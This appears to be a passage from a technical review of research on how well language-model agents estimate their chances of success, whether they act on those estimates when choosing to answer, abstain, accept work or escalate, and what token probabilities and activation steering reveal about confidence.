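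Kaddour and colleagues checked on 25 tasks whether models favour their own patches. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. Both models preferred the patches of GPT-5.2-Codex, which had the higher success rate on the full set of tasks, so this looks more like partial recognition of quality than favouritism. The test also used fresh reviewers, so it can't show how an agent judges work in the middle of its own conversation. A direct test would pause the same runs at the same points and ask both the working agent and a fresh one to estimate the chance of success. Until someone does this, the assessor's identity is only a plausible explanation for the contrast.

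### From single steps to whole tasks

All of these estimates concern the whole task. An agent can also estimate whether its next step is right, but it can be confident in every step of a task that will probably fail, because small risks add up. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the steps are independent and one error ruins the task, then the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Under the same assumptions, with a risk of failure λ at each of T steps, the chance of success is (1 − λ)ᵀ.

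Long tasks magnify errors in the estimates. Suppose an agent says 99% at each step but is right 98% of the time. That one-point calibration error would count as excellent in most studies. Over 100 steps, however, the agent's true chance of success is 13%, while its stated confidence implies 37%. To succeed on 90% of such tasks, the agent needs to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step. An agent that answers in whole percentages can't express the difference between 99.9% and 99%.

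Perfectly calibrated confidence at each step doesn't determine an agent's chance of completing the whole task, because that also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose every task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and an agent reports 99% confidence at each step and succeeds at each one 99% of the time. It completes 99% of tasks if the failures all fall in the same 1% of tasks, but none if every task contains exactly one failed step.

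The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

chance that every step succeeds = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T,

where q₂ is the chance that the second step succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Ordinary step calibration doesn't provide these numbers because it mixes steps that follow a clean start with steps that follow an error. Suppose the first step succeeds 90% of the time, and the second succeeds 95% of the time after a success but 35% of the time after a failure. The second step then succeeds 89% of the time overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 80%, but the agent gets both steps right 85.5% of the time.

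When errors tend to occur together, as in this example, multiplying the step success rates gives too low an estimate of the chance of avoiding every error. Lin and colleagues measured this effect with Qwen3.5-9B in the simulated household, counting a step as correct if it didn't move the agent further from its goal. Over 20 steps, the product of the success rates was 49%, but the agent avoided any wrong step 62% of the time. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual rate was 27%. How strongly errors were linked depended heavily on the definition of a correct step. The correlation between a step's success and having made no earlier errors was 0.04 under this lenient definition and 0.40 under a strict one that required progress.

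Overconfidence at each step can matter far more than correlation between errors at different steps. Lin and colleagues also had a model answer chains of four unrelated mathematics or trivia questions, and multiplied its confidence in the four answers. Calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on single answers grew to 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains. Errors tended to occur together in only one condition, and only weakly (a correlation of 0.09, barely distinguishable from zero). In that condition, compounded overconfidence contributed about 47 points to the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the correlation between errors contributed only about 5.

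The product also assumes that a single wrong step is fatal, but agents can often undo their mistakes. In the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B got back to where they had been before their first error about 60% of the time. However, only 10% and 8% of the runs with an error succeeded, because undoing the mistakes used up too many of the available steps. The agents' average confidence in the first wrong action was 86% and 84%, so it gave little warning of the error.

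Recent models still pass individual steps far more often than they solve whole tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine models on long programming tasks in which agents build on their own earlier code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of individual steps but solved only 18.5% of the tasks. Across all nine models, the share of steps passed fell from 40.7% to 27.8% as the tasks went on. An agent that estimated its chances on a long task from its success on the first steps would therefore be too optimistic, even if it had judged those steps correctly.

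### Estimates over whole runs

Asking an agent directly for its chance of finishing the task avoids the multiplication, but the answers can still be poorly calibrated. Lin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B for this estimate at every step as it answered 300 questions that required looking up several facts. The model was about 10 points underconfident in the early steps and 29 points overconfident in the late ones, although its overall calibration error was only 0.125. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72% against 66%) but had twice the calibration error. It was overconfident by 25 points early on and by 61 points late, although the last figure is based on only 13 estimates.

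An agent can become overconfident without changing its estimate if its chance of success falls as the run goes on. Qwen2.5-32B was right 77% of the time when it finished in three steps, but only 13% when it reached the limit of six. A run that is still going after five steps will probably fail, and the agent should lower its estimate for that reason alone.

Lin and colleagues compared the agents' estimates with a simple rule that predicted success from the number of steps taken so far. In the household tasks, where successful runs tend to finish early, the rule had an AUROC (0.5 is chance) of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B. The agents' own estimates scored only 0.53 and 0.29, respectively. Llama tended to be more confident in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, so a user would have done better to ignore its estimates. On the short question-answering tasks, the step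 count was a weak predictor, and Gemini's estimates ranked runs better than the rule did. Whether an agent's estimate adds anything to a step count may therefore depend on the model and the task.

The household runs also show that an agent's calibration on individual steps is a poor guide to its calibration on the whole task. Late in its runs, Qwen3.5-9B was 31 points underconfident about its steps and 42 points overconfident about the task. Someone who saw only the step estimates might have concluded that it was underconfident about the task too.

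Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on multi-turn tool-use tasks and on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. After each run, the model reread the record and judged whether it had succeeded. These judgments were fairly accurate on the tool-use tasks, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 when expressed as P(True). On the airline tasks, the AUROC for the same method ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. A model's success rate did not indicate how well it judged itself. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both succeeded on 74% of the airline tasks, but their AUROCs were 0.36 and 0.66. That difference is uncertain because each model failed only 13 times.

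Token probabilities from each turn have to be combined into one score for the whole task, and the results depended on how this was done. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, averaging one such score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23. No way of combining the turns worked for every model and task. Bouchard and Chauhan also ran each task three more times and checked whether the agent took similar actions. With the best version of each method chosen separately for each model and task, the average AUROC was 0.71 for this agreement between runs, 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.63 for token probabilities. These averages overstate how well all three methods would work in practice, since a user wouldn't know in advance which version to pick. Checking agreement also requires three extra runs, which may be impossible if the agent sends messages or changes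 real records.

Using information from the whole run can improve calibration more than ranking. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple statistical model on 48 features of an agent's token probabilities, such as how they changed from step to step. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, verbalized confidence had a calibration error of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.61. The trained model cut the error to 0.03 but raised the AUROC only to 0.64. When an agent nearly always fails, predicting failure nearly every time is enough for good calibration, so the error could fall this far while the ranking hardly improved. On the science questions of GPQA, where success was less rare, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71.

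An estimate that ranks runs well may only reflect how hard each task is. In Hathidara's experiments, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent's confidence had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58 in three simulated environments, which is close to guessing. After training on the outcomes of whole runs, the agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, so its confidence was more useful for deciding whether to hand over a task at the start than whether to abandon a run.

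### Newer models

Most of these studies used models that are now old. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which is mainly about whether agents can judge and control how long they work, includes somewhat newer results from preliminary experiments. Agents had to rebuild programs from scratch using only the compiled original and its documentation, then guess their score on hidden tests. The guess is an estimate of the work's quality rather than the probability of success, so an agent could accurately guess 86% and still fail a requirement to pass every test.

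Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points. Their estimates were often around 80% even when the real score was much lower, and had little correlation with their results. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes estimating about 95% when the real score was below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores by more than 10 points. It estimated 86% for two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

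Opus 5's underconfidence may not mean that it has become better than Opus 4.8 at recognising its failures. A model that always guesses around 85% will look overconfident when its work is poor and underconfident when its work is good. In these experiments, Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average, which puts its typical guess at about 85%, while Opus 5 passed about 97%. The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments asked for the guesses in slightly different ways.

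Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested the more recent Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but asked them to predict their running time rather than the quality of their work.

One of the programs was the source code of the programming language PHP. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both recognised that their attempts had gone badly and lowered their guesses to about 70%, but their real scores were 7% and 14.5%. A user who knew how rarely these models guess so low could have treated 70% as a reason to check, but one who didn't could have taken it to mean that the program mostly worked.

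## Whether agents act on the confidence they state

Two studies of whether models act on their estimates of success seem to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues found that language models answer nearly every question, however large the penalty for an error, even when their stated confidence is too low to justify answering. Barkan and colleagues found in their second experiment that models decide which jobs to take approximately rationally, given their estimated chances of success.

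Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier on single questions or short programming problems, so newer models, and agents on long tasks, may behave differently. Neither study gave the models anyone to ask for help. Wang and colleagues measured abstaining, and Barkan and colleagues measured declining a task, which amounts to abstaining before attempting it.

### Answering under stated penalties

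The instructions in RiskEval, Wang and colleagues' test, include the points rule described earlier, with the penalty λ for a wrong answer ranging from 0.1 to 100. Ten models answered 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam at each penalty and stated their confidence in each answer. They also answered the science questions in GPQA Diamond and the easier mathematics problems in GSM8K.

As the penalty rose, the models' average confidence stayed about the same, as it should, because a penalty doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. But the confidence threshold for answering, λ/(1 + λ), rose from 9% to 99%. The models should therefore have abstained more often, but their abstention rate barely increased.

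Wang and colleagues compare choices with stated confidence in two ways. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which a model follows the threshold rule, given its stated confidence. Normalized regret is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold when the model breaks the rule, and zero when it follows it. For example, at a penalty λ of 10, the threshold is 91%, so a model that answers with 71% confidence has a normalized regret of 0.20. Multiplying the regret by 1 + λ gives the expected loss at the model's stated confidence, which is 2.2 points here.

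The table shows the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are average points divided by 1 + λ. Always abstaining scores 0.

| | Average confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Score from own choices | Score with the rule imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
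| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | 0.135 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 18% | 0.097 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemma 3n | 88% | 37% | 0.069 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

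Models with low consistency can miss the threshold by very different amounts. Dividing the regret by the share of inconsistent choices gives the average distance from the threshold when a model broke the rule. For GPT-4.1-mini this was about 7 percentage points, since it usually stated around 91% confidence when it needed between 91% and 99%. For GPT-5-nano it was about 46 points. GPT-5-nano answered questions on which it gave itself roughly even odds, at penalties that called for near certainty, so it is the clearest case of a model ignoring its own estimate. Even a shortfall of 7 points, though, leads to a large expected loss when the penalty is 100.

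Both measures use stated confidence without checking whether it is accurate. A model that always states 100% confidence and always answers has perfect consistency, however often it is wrong. Qwen3-Next had the second-highest consistency in the table, partly because its stated confidence was so high, yet its calibration error was 0.82.

Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. Abstention and regret barely changed, which they attribute to a deep-seated tendency to answer. But both versions of the instructions also included the line "provide your best answer in your own words". That line could reasonably be read as a request for an answer, so the result is weaker evidence of such a tendency than it first seems.

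### Imposing the rule on stated confidence

The last column of the table shows what each model would have scored if a program had discarded every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. Every score improves, by between 0.31 and 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence is often useful but that the models don't use it. Yet all ten scores are still negative, so a user would do better to make the model abstain every time, which requires no confidence estimates.

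The reason is clear from how the score works. It equals

share of questions answered × (accuracy on those questions − threshold).

A negative score therefore means the answers that passed the threshold were right less often than the threshold requires. Answering fewer questions then raises the score, even if the discarded answers are chosen at random.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the gain came from answering fewer questions. If a model answers nearly everything, its policy consistency roughly equals the share of its answers that the imposed rule would keep. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that share is 62%. Discarding the other 38% at random would have raised its score from −0.775 to about −0.48, and discarding them by confidence raised it to −0.462. By the same estimate, random abstention accounts for at least 80% of the gain in each of the ten models. The imposed rule therefore shows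 that the models should have abstained far more on these very hard questions, but it is poor evidence that their confidence identifies which questions to abstain on.

The results on easier questions are more favourable. On GPQA Diamond at the same penalties, the imposed rule gave slightly positive scores for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini (0.007 each) and DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking (0.002). GPT-5-nano scored zero and the other six models scored below it. The highest possible score at a penalty of 10 is only 0.09, so small positive scores are more meaningful than they look. On GSM8K, nine of the ten models had positive scores with the rule, but the same nine also did without it because they got nearly everything right. GPT-5-nano did slightly worse with the rule because it was underconfident on these problems and the rule discarded correct answers.

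### Accepting and declining paid work

Barkan and colleagues gave models nine contracts in a row, each for one short Python problem. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. Declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model wrote its estimated likelihood of success and then its decision, on one line. It saw the result of each contract it accepted, and the whole history stayed in the conversation.

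The researchers drew the problems from 271 that every model in their original set had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They ran 512 sequences, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable problems, so half the contracts were worth taking. They adjusted the problems slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Accepting every contract or declining every contract earns $0 on average, while perfect choices earn $0.50 per contract.

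The models differed widely in how they responded to failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate or its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All of the models remained overconfident, still predicting success more than half the time after failing about half of the problems they attempted.

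The profits rose with little or no improvement in discrimination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve at all, GPT-4.1's improved slightly, and the AUROC of several smaller models fell. This is possible because average profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable problems accepted − share of unsolvable problems accepted).

The earlier agent, for example, states 90% before its successes and 80% before its failures. It would earn nothing if it accepted every contract above 75%, but it would earn the maximum if a few failures led it to require at least 85%. This kind of learning corrects a general bias without improving the ranking.

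The instructions made such learning easier by telling models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. It also helped that each problem could be solved by either every model or none, so a model could choose well by judging general difficulty, without knowing anything about its own abilities. And because half the problems were always solvable, a model that simply grew more cautious after every failure would look as if it had learned the right acceptance rate.

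### How far the choices were rational

Barkan and colleagues call a model's choices rational if the model accepts a contract exactly when its stated likelihood of success is above some threshold, and if those choices maximize the expected value of a utility function that increases with money.

To test the first condition, they grouped contracts by how much the model had earned so far, from −$8 to $8. In each group, they picked the threshold that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly classified nearly all the decisions for every model.

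For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this is evidence of a link between confidence and choice. It accepted about half of the later contracts, so a threshold unrelated to its decisions would misclassify many of them. The result is weaker evidence for a model that accepts almost every contract. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold of zero classifies 95% of its decisions correctly even if its stated likelihoods are random numbers. Barkan and colleagues report no such baseline. They also fitted and tested the thresholds on the same decisions, and gave each earnings group equal weight, including very small groups that some threshold will almost always fit. For example, a model can reach $8 before the ninth contract only by succeeding eight times in a row, and just two of the 512 sequences begin with eight solvable problems.

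The second condition adds no evidence, because the researchers worked out the utility function from the thresholds. They assume that a model whose likelihood of success is exactly at the threshold p doesn't mind whether it accepts. If u(w) is the utility of having w dollars, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

which rearranges to

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p)/p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

Each dollar is therefore worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the one before, or two thirds as much when the threshold p is 60%. This factor is positive for any threshold between 0 and 100%, so the resulting function always increases with money, and any set of choices would have passed this test.

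The estimate of risk aversion also comes from the thresholds. With $1 to gain or lose, an agent that maximizes average profit accepts a task when its estimated chance of success is above 50%. The models' thresholds were higher, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. But a model might also have an 80% threshold because it succeeds at only half the tasks it rates at 80%, or because it was following instructions to decline when unsure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated likelihoods did, which fits all three explanations.

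The experiment supports the claim that, at one fixed set of stakes, some models' decisions agree closely with the likelihoods they state just beforehand. This is narrower than the claim that the models are rational.

### The range of stakes

Different stakes explain much of the apparent conflict. At a penalty of 1, RiskEval has the same payoffs as Barkan and colleagues' contracts. The models it tested mostly acted in line with their stated confidence at penalties up to 5, and this consistency collapsed only at 10 and above. Barkan and colleagues never varied the payoffs. A model with a fixed threshold of 60% would look rational in their experiment and indifferent to the penalty in RiskEval.

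Other work also suggests that models have their own confidence thresholds for answering, which instructions only partly change. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, when given no threshold, was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of about 39%. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, writes that the same research found that GPT-4o abstained more when told to use a higher threshold, but still abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if its confidence was above 10%.

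Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested stronger models on 4,326 factual questions. They told the models the confidence threshold for answering, so the models didn't have to derive it from a penalty. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. The models may have responded too weakly to the threshold or overestimated their accuracy, and the study can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't collect confidence estimates.

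A fixed threshold can't explain everything, however. Something else made the models in RiskEval more willing to proceed than those in the contract experiment. GPT-5-nano answered nearly all of the hard RiskEval questions with an average confidence of 51%, whereas every model in the contract experiment had a threshold above 50%.

### Wording and the habit of answering

The wording of the choice may well explain why the results differ. Barkan and colleagues required a YES or NO and told models to decline when unsure, while RiskEval asked for the model's best answer. Moon tested the effect of wording on twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated confidence threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of factual questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have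 increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is applying the threshold. Moon checked this more directly by asking the models for their confidence in a separate turn. The models answered only 6 percentage points more often when their confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Some models declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one on up to 40% of questions. Poor calibration can't produce that pattern unless changing the threshold also changes the model's confidence.

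Payoffs can also affect a model's behaviour in the way that wording does. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. The model abstained on 48% of the questions it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 points pushed the threshold above 99%, but the model still abstained on only 47% of those questions. When the reward for abstaining was raised to 40 points instead, it abstained on 78%. Abstaining then scored more than even a correct answer, yet the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. It seems to have reacted to the mention of a large reward without working out what the reward implied.

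*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used multiple-choice questions that had no correct option and varied the penalty and the abstention instruction separately. According to Moon's summary, the instruction mattered more than the size of the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that models answer by default because of how they are evaluated. Most popular benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help, and developers select and tune models by their benchmark scores. RiskEval resembles an exam and addresses the model as a "careful expert test-taker". A habit learned from exams might apply there but not to a job offer, which could explain why models declined contracts but not questions. But if one added line can raise abstention from 20% to 91%, the habit is fairly easy to override, at least in small models.

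### Deciding before or after answering

In the contract experiment, the model made its decision before writing any code, but in RiskEval it had to solve the problem, judge the solution and weigh the penalty in one reply. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) found that combining these tasks causes much of the difficulty models have in deciding whether to answer. They gave six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families a scoring rule under which a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of science questions, but they refused 93% to 99% of the time when offered a gamble with the same payoffs and no question to answer.

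Using separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision whether to answer helped when the penalty for errors was large. On GPQA, with 1 point for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one, the average score rose from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt left it at −3.43. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed the separate prompts. But −1.31 is still worse than refusing every question, so the objection to RiskEval's imposed rule also applies here. When the penalty was small, separate prompts made scores worse, because the models refused questions on which even a random guess would have gained points on average.

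Moon removed the need to estimate confidence by telling models the probability that a proposed answer was correct. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when no question was attached, which agrees with Wu and colleagues, although small models did badly either way. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.46 with the question attached. But a model that can apply a probability it is given won't necessarily apply its own estimate. When Qwen3-14B had to decide about its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

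The order of confidence and choice also matters because a stated confidence can influence the choice that follows. RiskEval asked for an answer and then a confidence level, so the number often came too late to have this effect. In the contract experiment the number came first, and a model that has just written "40%" may write "NO" mainly to stay consistent. *Nudgeability* (2026) shows how easily such cues can steer a decision. Replacing expressions of doubt with expressions of confidence shifted open models' delegation rates by a median of 20.6 points. Whether a model's decision on a problem changed had little to do with whether it could solve that problem unaided.

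Asking a model for its confidence can also change its decision. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions when asked for its confidence, but only 25% when Zong and colleagues dropped the request, and the additional abstentions were poorly targeted. The decision may even influence the stated confidence, since *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer better than whether the answer is right.

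### An experiment that could separate the explanations

No study has varied these factors together on the same models and tasks. A decisive experiment would present each task both as a contract and as a question, with the same explicit choice to proceed or abstain, at penalties of 1, 10 and 100. A model that responds to the penalty would raise its confidence threshold for proceeding from 50% to 91% to 99% in both versions. A model with a habit of answering questions would proceed more often in the question version at every penalty. A model with a fixed threshold would proceed just as often at high penalties as at low ones in both versions.

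The experiment would also have to vary whether the model states its confidence before the choice, after it, or in a separate conversation. In some runs, the researchers could replace the model's estimate with a different number before it chooses. If changing 60% to 95% makes the model proceed, the number influences the choice. Otherwise, the agreement between the model's stated confidence and its choice must come from something else.

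The tasks should have success rates between 0 and 100%, measured by repeated attempts, and these rates should differ between models so that a model can't rely on judging general difficulty alone. Varying the share of solvable tasks would show whether a model that has failed a few times learns the right acceptance rate or only becomes more cautious. At a penalty of 100, the model would need to report its confidence in tenths of a percent. Researchers could then fit each model's threshold on half of the tasks and test it on the other half, comparing its score with the scores from always abstaining and from abstaining at random equally often.

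## What internal signals of confidence predict

Most of the estimates discussed so far are numbers that a model stated when asked. Models also carry signals of confidence in the probabilities they assign to possible answers and in their activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing text. These signals might predict failures that stated confidence does not.

An internal confidence signal can make an agent escalate at the right moments only if the model contains information about its chances of success, that information predicts failure, and the model uses it to decide whether to escalate. These are separate claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

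To test whether a model's activations contain some information, such as whether an answer is right, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier (often logistic regression), to predict it from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether its behavior changes. In activation steering, they subtract the average activations in one kind of case from the average in another, such as low-confidence cases from high-confidence ones, and add the difference to the activations while the model runs. To test whether a signal predicts failure, researchers compare it with actual outcomes, using a measure such as AUROC.

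Token-probability confidence needs no training. Before writing each token, a model gives every candidate a score z and converts the scores into probabilities. If the answer to a multiple-choice question must be a single digit, the probability of the digit "2" is the model's confidence in option 2. Chat models' probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers divide the scores by a constant τ, the scaling temperature:

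p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ).

If two options' scores differ by 4.1, the model's own probabilities are 98% and 2%. With τ = 4.1 they become 73% and 27%, and the preferred option stays the same.

### Confidence and abstention

In the 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models use this kind of confidence. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, without reasoning first. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

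In the first of four phases, the models had to pick an answer, and the researchers recorded the calibrated probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. GPT-4o abstained less often on questions where it had been more confident in the first phase, and the fitted curve puts its abstention rate at 50% when its confidence was about 77%. Kumaran and colleagues call this an implicit threshold because they had not given the model one. By the same method, the threshold was about 74% for DeepSeek and 68% for Qwen, well above Gemma's 39%.

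GPT-4o's threshold is far from sharp. On the fitted curve, the chance of abstaining is

1 / (1 + exp((c − 0.77)/0.20)),

where c is confidence. GPT-4o would abstain 73% of the time at a confidence of 57%, and still 27% of the time at 97%. The location is uncertain too. The 77% comes from a fit that also includes question difficulty, while the coefficients for a fit on confidence alone put the halfway point at 56%.

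To measure difficulty, the researchers ran GPT-4o 20 times on each question with the options in different orders and took the share of correct runs. They use this share as a control, but it also directly measures GPT-4o's probability of success. It explained much less of the abstention than confidence did, with a McFadden's pseudo-R² (where 0 means no explanatory power) of 0.019 against 0.106 for confidence, and it added almost nothing to a fit that already included confidence. This supports the researchers' conclusion that GPT-4o's choices follow its confidence. The result is less encouraging for escalation, because the choices followed the measured chance of failure only weakly. The comparison is slightly biased against the measured share, because the share averages over many option orders, while each abstention concerned one order.

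The instructions also complicate the result because they warned that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Every question did have a correct answer, so an abstention may reflect the warning rather than the model's low confidence in its own knowledge. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a follow-up with a similar design, removing such a warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate from 72.2% to 34.6%. The 77% threshold is therefore specific to this wording, and GPT-4o may have no fixed threshold.

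### How much the choice loses

If GPT-4o had abstained mainly on the questions it would get wrong, its accuracy on the rest should have risen sharply. It rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. The other models gained little as well. The table gives each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer, calculated from its shares of right and wrong answers. (For Qwen and Gemma, the paper's text gives 73.1% and 60.5%, which don't match those shares.)

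| | Abstained | Accuracy when it had to answer everything | Accuracy on the questions it chose to answer | AUROC of token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.1% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 67.7% | 76.7% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 65.8% | 71.4% | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 55.1% | 57.1% | 0.63 |

If GPT-4o's answers had stayed the same between the two phases, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

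Its token-probability confidence could have done better. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 alongside the calibration, which used a separate set of questions. On the 1,000 test questions it was 0.746, and the follow-up found 0.742 for the same model on 2,000 questions of this type, so the lower figure is safer to use. As a rough estimate, if confidence follows separate normal distributions of equal width for right and wrong answers, keeping the 43.4% of answers with the highest confidence would give an accuracy of about 82% with an AUROC of 0.746 and about 94% with an AUROC of 0.90.

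Too little of the information in GPT-4o's probabilities affected its choices about when to abstain, and this loss matters under realistic penalties. If an error carries a penalty of 4 and an abstention a penalty of 1, GPT-4o's own choices averaged a penalty of 1.10 per question, which is worse than the 1 it would get by always abstaining. Abstaining equally often, but on the questions with the lowest confidence, would reduce the average to about 0.88, which is better than always abstaining.

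### Steering a model towards abstention

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because something else drives both. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed the model's activations directly, using Gemma 3 27B because its weights are public. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's to get a direction, then added or subtracted that direction just before Gemma answered 500 other questions.

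Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

It is harder to tell whether the direction represents confidence in being right. The researchers built it from the difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so it may partly capture a simple preference for the abstain option. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between abstaining and answering, and 26% to a change in how probability translates into choice. But Gemma picks whichever option has the highest probability, so a shift of probability towards abstaining is almost the same event as abstaining and does little to explain why Gemma abstains.

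Between the two extremes of steering, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. If its answers to the original questions stayed the same, it got about 51% of the additional questions right. Steering thus had a large effect on how often Gemma abstained, but its steered choice of whether to answer separated likely successes from likely failures only slightly.

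### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. Otherwise, the models were to choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. This is closer than simple abstention to an agent's decision to escalate.

All four models asked for advice more often as the threshold rose, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they asked about. In GPT-4o, confidence and the threshold had effects of about the same size. The instruction requires models to respond to both, but they followed it loosely. At 80% confidence, a model that follows the instruction should switch from answering to asking when the threshold passes 80%. The fitted switching point was 46% for GPT-4o, 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek, so all four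 asked too readily at that confidence. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they offered perfect advice and mentioned no downside to asking.

Even DeepSeek, which had the most accurate switching point, was unreliable on individual questions. According to its fitted curve, when DeepSeek is 80% confident, it asks 16% of the time at a threshold of 10% and answers 35% of the time at a threshold of 100%. For GPT-4o, each 10-point increase in the threshold improved accuracy on the answered questions by only about 1.1 points.

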